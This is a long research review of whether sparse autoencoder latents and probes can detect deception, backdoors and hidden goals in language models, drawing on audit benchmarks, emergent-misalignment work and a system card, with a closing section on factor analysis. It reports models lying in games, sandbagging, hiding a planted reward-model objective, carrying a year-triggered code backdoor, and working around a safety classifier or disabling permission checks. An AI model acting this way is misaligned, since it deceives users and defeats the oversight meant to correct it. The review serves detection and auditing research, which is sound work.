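*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a 2025 post by the paper's two lead authors, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team built a strong alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. At one point SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the team had compared each method's best test scores, which nobody would know in advance. When the team chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably pick the better method.

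### Choosing a latent by its label

An overseer with no labelled examples might search the dictionary's labels for "deception". *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested how well this works for ordinary concepts. At each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, it took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept and, for the test, harder negative examples that used related words in a different sense.

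One of the simplest methods they tried, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average activation on texts without it. The resulting direction is used to detect the concept.

They also tested steering towards each concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers:

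| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen by examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |

(LoRA is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of additional weights.)

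Choosing the latent by examples instead of by label closed about 90 percent of the detection gap between the SAE and difference in means. So the dictionaries usually contained a fairly good detector, but choosing by label often picked a different latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's poor results are partly due to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss abstract concepts.

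This is less encouraging for deception than it seems. Counting words did almost as well as the best latent, so a text's vocabulary was usually enough to identify the concept, but it may not be enough to identify a lie. Prompting did better than either way of choosing a latent, and it needed no labelled examples.

Better labels may help more with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They labelled a latent "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely in other posts. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting did better.

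This is good evidence that the original benchmark underestimated what latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the latents and tags that matched best, so they already knew that the dictionary had a suitable latent for each concept. An overseer who starts with the concept "deception" doesn't know whether the dictionary has a suitable latent for it. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with the AxBench labels, which suggests that some of the improvement came from simpler concepts.

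### Latents during a lie

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared linear probes with SAE probes for detecting deception. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better there too. Apollo's datasets, which Yoo and Skapars later reused, include role-played deception, sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) and false reports about insider trading.

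DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, instead looked at latents already labeled as related to deception. They adapted a party game in which one player leads a faction and has to hide it. The prompt gives the model an invented record of the earlier rounds and the role of secret leader. The other players then ask which side it is on. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, and nobody enforces the game's rule against lying.

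The team tested 38 models, with between 2 and 30 trials each, and every model lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least often, in two of ten trials. The team then inspected Gemma Scope latents on some of the lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. Only one of the latents that the team expected to be active, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

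They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by changing more than 100 latents from a Goodfire dictionary whose labels related to deception. The model kept lying whether they set a latent to its minimum or raised it. To check that the method could remove a simple topic, they suppressed a latent for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

These results are suggestive, but they don't provide the miss rate and false-alarm rate an overseer would need. The game is also an ambiguous test of deception, because the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and the players it misleads exist only in the text. A latent for deceiving the real user could correctly stay inactive. But a latent for deception as a topic should be active in a game about lying, and several of the labels describe that kind of latent, so at least those labels seem wrong or too broad. The steering result is weaker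 evidence against the labels, because other latents may have carried the same information.

Unlabelled latents looked more promising in a second experiment. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the responses in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. They ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between the two groups. The two kinds of response formed clear clusters in plots of the latent activations.

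But carrying out an illegal trade isn't the same as deceiving someone. In the dictionary for a smaller Llama model, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". These latents may have separated responses about making a trade from responses about refusing to make one. The team also used the same prompts to choose the latents and draw the plots, so the clusters don't show how accurately the latents would classify new responses.

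### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer SAE designs had not clearly improved detection by 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Probes did slightly better with the later designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found almost no gap between probes on activations and probes on dictionary latents in a larger model, mainly because both did badly. The model was Gemma 2 27B, and the dictionary had about 131,000 latents. Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained the probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on other kinds of lie. The table shows the AUROC of logistic regression on the activations and on the latents. The last two columns give an estimate of the best achievable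 result, from probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Those probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Activations | Latents | Best case, activations | Best case, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
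| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Averaged over the four tests, the AUROC is 0.50 for activations and 0.48 for latents, so neither probe did better than guessing. On the last test, both usually gave the honest statement a higher score than the lie. At the default threshold, the latent probe caught fewer lies than the activation probe in every test, including 13 percent of the false denials of hazardous knowledge compared with 32 percent.

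The best-case columns are more favourable to SAEs, because the latents kept nearly all the information about lying that a linear probe could find in the activations after the follow-up question. So the main obstacle in this experiment was learning a direction that worked for other kinds of lie, and translating the activations into latents didn't remove that obstacle. Moustafa and colleagues tested the SAE at only one layer and didn't test the differences for statistical significance, so small gaps mean little.

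Probes trained on labelled examples have meanwhile improved. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), probes trained on 163,016 transcripts detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.987, in tests that included a 397-billion-parameter model. But probes may still miss some kinds of deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for two Llama models scored at least 0.90 on lies the models had been told to tell, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies.

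The gap has narrowed for steering with carefully labelled latents, but there is no good evidence that it has closed for detecting deception. The one close match was on Gemma 2 27B, where the latents did about as well as a detector that an overseer couldn't use.

### Finding faults in the data

SAEs were more helpful for checking the datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that all the harmful prompts were instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The sets also had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the main comparison.

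The comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAE was, because the dense probe also learned from the cleaned data. Without the SAE, the probe might have relied on the question marks and done worse on shifted prompts. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two of their datasets. One tested whether human writing could be told apart from ChatGPT text. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The other dataset was CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it did not match the labels really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences,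 the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25 percent of the labels.

Simpler tools revealed the same faults. When the team ran an ordinary probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, punctuation received the highest scores. In the grammar dataset, the team found many of the mistakes by listing sentences whose labels differed from logistic regression's predictions.

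The SAE still had two advantages. It was convenient, since public websites already list the labels and strongest examples for many latents. A dictionary can also have separate latents for the second and third most important accidental cues, whereas an ordinary probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so its strongest examples may reveal only the most important one. The probing study's lead authors think their simpler method would miss these lesser cues on some datasets.

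The grammar latent also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, although the two were about equally accurate overall. This is probably because the regression learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE learned the latent without any labels. An overseer with unreliable labels for deception could similarly use latents to help decide which examples to check by hand.

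### Would a perfect dictionary do better?

One reader of the post on SAE probing objected that even an ideal SAE might lose these comparisons. A dictionary could contain every feature the model represents at one layer, with no reconstruction error, but the model might not represent the answer to a given task there, or might represent it only as a combination of many features. A probe limited to 16 latents would then do badly, while an ordinary probe could add up hundreds of weak clues. Researchers could still use the ideal dictionary to work out how the model operates.

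This is a fair objection to using probe scores to measure how well a dictionary describes the model, but it is less helpful to an overseer who wants to detect deception. If the dictionary splits deception into many features, the overseer needs labelled examples to learn how to combine them, and could use those examples to train an ordinary probe instead. One participant in the same discussion accepted in reply that SAEs may capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, but pointed out that this makes them much less useful in practice.

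*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs differently. In detection and steering, researchers choose the concept first, so methods that learn directly from examples of it have an advantage. The paper argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model's decisions.

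## Can dictionaries reveal goals that nobody thought to look for?

An overseer can train a probe on examples of harmful prompts, but not on examples of a goal that nobody has thought of. A dictionary might still contain a latent for such a goal. So far, dictionaries have been most useful when researchers could compare a model before and after brief fine-tuning. They have added little in benchmarks where an auditor has only one model to examine.

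### One behaviour, many goals

A person can label a prompt as harmful just by reading it. Goals are harder to label because the same behaviour can serve many of them. A model that writes careful, accurate reports may be trying to help its users, to get high ratings or to avoid being retrained. All three goals favour accurate reports as long as someone checks them. They lead to different behaviour only in unusual situations, such as when an error would please the reader and nobody could detect it. If one task in 10,000 is like this, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of containing none.

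Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes behaviour about this rare. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model did things such as working around a safety classifier or launching other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic judged that it did so to complete users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. So even after someone has caught the behaviour, they still have to interpret what goal lay behind it.

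A latent labelled "wants high ratings" could track any of three things:

- A described goal, which the text mentions. For example, the model may be summarising an article about students who will do anything for good marks.
- A behavioural tendency, such as flattering users. This may raise ratings, but the model could do it out of habit.
- A represented goal. Here the model has an internal variable for an outcome, and its choices depend on that variable. Changing the variable should change what the model works towards, even in unfamiliar situations.

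Only a represented goal would help an overseer predict what the model will do when flattery no longer raises its ratings.

### The case for an open search

A behavioural test can reveal a goal only if it includes a situation where the goal changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues add that safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) are not robust to a model that behaves well to deceive. If the model represents its goal even while behaving well, an SAE could in principle detect it from ordinary text.

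Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are suited to finding unknown concepts, and they cite several successes. In one, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how much readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model name those latents. The resulting hypotheses about what predicts engagement were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, including prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

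This use of SAEs can also work when latents are unreliable. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, researchers can still label the headlines for surprise themselves and check whether surprise predicts engagement. Missed cases matter much more when the latent itself is used as the detector.

But "unknown" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers didn't know which concept would predict engagement, but they knew they wanted to explain engagement and had measured it for every headline. An overseer looking for a hidden goal may have no such measure. So how far the argument applies to oversight depends on what the researchers in each case already had, such as a known misbehaviour or a second model for comparison.

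### An audit with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective. The model also began to exploit errors that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just separate habits.

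*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. The successful teams used SAEs, tried to provoke the behaviour, and searched the training data. Nobody had told the teams about a particular misbehaviour, so their search was more open than most, although they knew the model might have a hidden problem.

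The result is encouraging for dictionaries, but we can't tell how much they contributed. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data. The data included documents that described the errors, so a team with the data could find strong clues without an SAE. A latent for errors in reward models might also reflect what the model had read about rather than what it was pursuing.

The audit also introduced a method that doesn't use activations. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

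### Before and after fine-tuning

The clearest success for dictionaries began with a known misbehaviour. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

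To find the cause, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on part of its original training text. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers. For each latent i, compute Δᵢ, its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average activation before.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
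3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the ten latents that best produce malicious answers without making the output incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which these ten latents are most active.

The most effective latent had the tenth-largest increase. It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

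This is a good example of what Peng, Movva and colleagues have in mind. Nobody had to propose that bad advice about cars would make the model act like a villain from fiction. Wang and colleagues also report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods.

The search relied on the known misbehaviour twice, first to choose the prompts and then to grade answers as malicious. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first part of the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 with the largest increases. An auditor reading a list of 100 would probably notice a latent for toxic speech, though perhaps not one for sarcasm in fiction. But the auditor would still need both versions of the model, and nobody tested whether the causal step would work without a known misbehaviour.

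The latent could also give early warning. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, its activation had already risen, but the model still scored zero on the misbehaviour tests. Misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main tests too, but it had become more deceptive on others. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch when they made these comparisons.

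Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. The misbehaviour was obvious and easy to reproduce, and it was probably one of the largest changes that such brief, narrow fine-tuning made to the model. The latent also seems to represent a behavioural tendency rather than a goal. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and there is no sign that it represents an outcome the model was pursuing.

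Later work has used the discovery as a starting point. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks latents in a similar way, keeping the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject area. The researchers already had a hypothesis about what to look for when they then chose latents by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or sarcasm.

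A backdoor is a harder target, because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger is present. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of dictionary. A crosscoder learns from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models joined into one list, while a differential SAE learns from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's.

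Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5 percent of test samples where it was strongest, and scored it by

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger samples that the latent flags). A latent could flag only 125 of the 2,500 test samples, but 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent would therefore have a recall of 0.25, and its F1 and score would both be 0.40. The differential SAE's best latent reached or nearly reached this maximum at all four layers Kumar tested. The crosscoder's best latent usually scored below 0.03, though it reached 0.235 in one case.

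So subtracting the two models' activations made the backdoor much easier to isolate, at least compared with a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty. But Kumar already knew the trigger, supplied 500 samples containing it, and used their labels to pick the best of as many as 30,720 latents. An overseer who didn't know the trigger might have no samples that activated the latent. The latent might also just respond to the year 2024 rather than to the backdoor. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned to change something harmless when the year is 2024, such as the style of its comments.

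### Audit benchmarks of 2026

AuditBench tests auditors who have access only to the altered model. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 have also been trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right.

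The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had another language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and did not use the audited model's activations. SAEs made little difference for any of the four training methods that Sheshadri and colleagues used on the models.

SAEs did help with one model that was selectively hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. Active latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, where the bias showed. Open search is meant to produce this kind of discovery, but two tools that relied only on prompting succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

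Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE provided a relevant clue, since some latents responded to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use it and asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so the poor results aren't due solely to the dictionary.

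In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used hidden rules simple enough to state exactly. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions. Each model received ten pieces of information, and its rule used between one and four of them. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, others to give a false explanation, and the rest to give none.

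One language model saw ten decisions, sometimes along with the output of a tool, and wrote down a likely rule. Another applied this rule to new cases. The table shows the percentage of the new decisions they predicted correctly:

| Information available | No explanation training | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| With the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
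| With SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| With relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the decision. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a piece of information belonged to the rule explained 56 percent of the variance in these scores, but only about 2 percent or less of the variance in scores based on SAE latents. The latents reflected what was in the prompt, such as the level of oversight, but not whether the decision depended on it.

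This matters for goals because a represented goal is defined by how choices depend on it. A list of active latents may show that a model represents the absence of oversight without showing that it behaves differently because of it. However, the dictionaries in this test came from Gemma Scope and were trained on models without the planted rules, so they may have lacked suitable latents.

Planted behaviours may also make interpretability tools look more useful than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that narrow fine-tuning often activates a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can succeed just by looking for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is more often something in the prompt.

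They therefore collected strange behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

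Access to SAE latents didn't help. Over 1,294 such questions about Gemma, it changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and no change was statistically significant. Two tools that describe activations in English didn't help either. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

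Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether people need such tools to come up with hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a tool that translates activations into English had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. The researchers gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause the tool had suggested among its first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

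This weakens the argument for open search when someone has already noticed a strange behaviour, since a language model may be able to guess the cause without seeing activations. It matters less for a hidden goal that has not yet affected behaviour, because the overseer would have nothing to describe. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be useful for scanning many transcripts or finding what fine-tuning has changed.

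### Latents in a system card

Anthropic scanned transcripts in this way for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. It started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for them. It added latents that researchers had noticed while reading transcripts. It then flagged transcripts from the model's training in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set.

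Researchers had named most of the concepts here in advance, but not the incidents they would find. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation" led them to an episode in which the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. In another episode, a latent for guilt and shame was active while the model planned to empty some files because a bug in the training task had left it without a tool for deleting them. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions. The latents helped researchers choose what to read, but people still had to work out what had happened.

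Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Even in the rest, the latents weren't enough to determine what the model was trying to do. In one case, a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, so the model planned for the user to add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, but a tool that describes activations in English indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate.

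Steering gave another reason not to treat such latents as goals. In an episode where the model was searching for login credentials, researchers added the direction of a latent for unsafe and risky code. The model searched less because it more often refused to continue. It also searched less when they subtracted the direction, but because it didn't consider searching and carried on by ordinary means. If the latent represented the goal of getting the credentials, strengthening it should have made the model search more. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its wrongness.

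Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stages of training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to particular representations. Comparing a model before and after training may therefore work less well for a full training process than for the brief fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Goals and plans in game-playing networks

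Researchers have found clearer examples of represented goals in small networks that play games. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so its behaviour in training was compatible with at least two goals.

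The researchers looked inside the network for a record of the cheese's position and found eleven channels (map-like grids of activations) that tracked it. By changing these channels, they could partly control where the network went. This is much stronger evidence that the network represents a goal than a label on a latent would be, because the researchers could change the target and predict the new behaviour.

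In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes revealed the network's plan before it made the moves. Changing the network's activations along the directions the probes had learned changed what it did.

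Both teams knew what kind of variable to look for, as did researchers who had earlier read the state of an Othello board from a network's activations. Games make this easier because they have a limited number of squares and moves, and the network's later moves provide labels for its earlier plans.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses SAEs to look for plans in chess without labelled concepts. It notes that a plan involves a sequence of positions, and that finding such concepts requires considering an optimal line of play. Even this search therefore starts with an assumption about the form a plan takes. Most SAEs for language models learn from one token's activation at a time, so they may have no single latent for a goal that the model pursues over thousands of tokens.

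## How can a search for a named variable go wrong?

When researchers found goals and plans in game-playing networks, they already knew what kind of variable to look for. This saves searching through thousands of latents, but a flexible method can seem to confirm almost any hypothesis, and labels can track something other than the variable they name. Psychologists ran into the first problem when they began to rotate factors towards their theories.

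### Rotating towards a target

Procrustes rotation, which Gurven and colleagues used to compare Tsimane and American factors, can also turn factors towards a theory. The researcher specifies a pattern of loadings, called the target. If Λ holds the loadings from a new analysis and T holds the target, the orthogonal version finds the rotation Q that minimises

‖ΛQ − T‖²

To find the rotation Q, the researcher computes the singular value decomposition ΛᵀT = USVᵀ, which splits the matrix into two rotations and a set of stretches. The researcher then sets Q = UVᵀ. This keeps the axes at right angles, which limits overfitting, as *On Great Ape Personality Structure* points out. Other versions of the method let the factors correlate.

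John Hurley and Raymond Cattell named the Procrustes method in 1962 and warned that it could make almost any data fit almost any hypothesis. In Greek myth, Procrustes stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit a bed.

The earlier example with four tests shows how this can happen. One researcher believes in separate verbal and mathematical abilities, and another in a general ability plus a leaning towards words or numbers. If each rotates the same loadings towards their own target, both get a congruence of 1.00. The method can still reject some theories. If a third researcher thinks vocabulary belongs with algebra, and reading with arithmetic, the best orthogonal rotation gives an average congruence of only 0.50.

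It rejects fewer as the number of factors grows. If a random target's loadings are equally likely to be positive or negative, a factor that can point anywhere in the space of the loadings will typically have a cosine of about √(k/n) with it, where n is the number of tests and k is the number of factors. That is 0.41 for 30 tests and five factors, and 0.56 for 35 tests and 11 factors. Either match would look weak to a researcher who compared the whole pattern of loadings, but checking only whether tests load highly where the theory predicts is a much easier standard to meet. Rotating 11 factors involves 55 free angles, while a theory with three tests per factor predicts only 33 high loadings.

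### Random theories of intelligence

J. P. Guilford, an American psychologist, proposed that intelligence consists of 120 separate abilities, each combining one of five mental operations, such as memory, with one of four kinds of content and one of six kinds of product. *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Selected Factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model* (Butler, 1990) describes about 40 analyses that Guilford's project carried out between 1949 and 1969. His team rotated the factors graphically at first, and later towards the abilities that the theory predicted.

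In 1973 John Horn and John Knapp tested how strongly this agreement supported Guilford's model. They generated theories by assigning tests to factors at random, and rotated Guilford's data towards those theories instead. The random theories also appeared well supported. Horn and Knapp concluded that the factor-analytic evidence for Guilford's model was no better than the evidence for other theories of ability.

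They also suggested reporting both the share of predicted high loadings that appear (hits) and the share of observed high loadings that the theory didn't predict (extras). Suppose a theory predicts 33 high loadings, and the analysis finds 28 of them plus 20 others. The hit rate is 85 percent, but 42 percent of the observed high loadings are extras.

The random targets showed that Guilford's evidence was weak, but they didn't show that his theory was false. Later researchers tested the theory with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), which fixes in advance which loadings are zero and then measures how well the model reproduces the correlations. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) reanalysed seven of Guilford's datasets. Models with uncorrelated factors, which Guilford had long preferred, didn't fit. A version with correlated factors did better than a rival model that also had correlated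 factors.

In 1987 Khattab and colleagues used 35 tests to compare 11 correlated Guilford factors with a single factor, no factors and a randomly generated set of factors. According to Butler, the results indicated that the 11 abilities were distinguishable. Butler's reanalysis of three datasets supported a correlated version of Guilford's model, but also hierarchical models with broader factors. So parts of Guilford's theory held up under fairer tests, although the data also supported alternatives.

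### When a stated model doesn't fit

The Big Five had the opposite problem. Exploratory analyses kept finding the five factors, but confirmatory tests rejected them. McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, tested 229 adults with a 240-item questionnaire that measures six narrower traits, or facets, for each factor. Their confirmatory models roughly matched the expected structure but didn't fit the data well.

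One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² measures how far a model's predicted covariances are from the observed ones, and df is the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of parameters the model estimates. The subscript m stands for the researcher's model, and 0 for a model in which nothing correlates. Replication Index's *Evaluating the Structure of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (2024) reports a CFI of 0.84 for McCrae and colleagues' most permissive model. The usual standard is 0.95. Aluja, García López and colleagues point out in *Invariance of the "NEO-PI-R" factor structure across exploratory and confirmatory factor analyses* that other confirmatory tests have generally failed too.

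A model can fail this test because of many small errors. Suppose anger loads 0.6 on neuroticism and −0.4 on agreeableness, while trust loads 0.7 on agreeableness alone. If the two factors are independent, anger and trust correlate at −0.28. A model in which each facet loads on only one factor predicts a correlation of zero. With 30 facets, a model can make dozens of such errors.

McCrae and colleagues concluded that CFA relies on questionable assumptions. They recommended Procrustes rotation instead, and used it to recover the five factors from Chinese and Japanese versions of the questionnaire. Their approach is much safer than Guilford's use of targets, because their target came from earlier data and five factors leave less freedom than eleven. But Procrustes rotation still rotates the data towards the expected answer, so it can't replace a method that might reject that answer.

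The other remedy is to adjust the model until it fits. Software lists modification indices, which estimate how much χ² would fall if the researcher added one more parameter. With 30 facets and five factors, there are 120 possible secondary loadings and 435 possible correlations between the parts of two facets that the factors don't explain. If nothing real were missing from the model, about 28 of these 555 additions would look significant at the 5 percent level. A model with all 435 correlations would fit any data perfectly, whatever the theory.

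Replication Index defends a more careful version of this approach. It developed one model over many iterations on four datasets, and considered an addition only if it was predicted to lower χ² by at least 25, or by 2,000 in the large datasets. The final model fitted acceptably, and nearly all facets loaded on their expected factors. These results are good evidence that the five factors are a reasonable summary and that CFA can be used to study them.

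The adjustments were less stable. Of 14 added correlations that involved neuroticism or extraversion facets and averaged at least 0.2 in size, only three were that large in all four datasets. Replication Index attributes most of the others to the wording of particular questions, which is plausible. However, the same four datasets were used to both adjust and test the model, so the next test should use a fifth dataset and allow no further changes.

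### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can also confirm a hypothesis too easily. A high score may mean that the model represents the property, or only that the probe has learned the task from whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check much like Horn and Knapp's random theories.

Their main task was to label each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective. No language model would have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

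| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally good when judged only on the real labels. The larger network learned random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its high score is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

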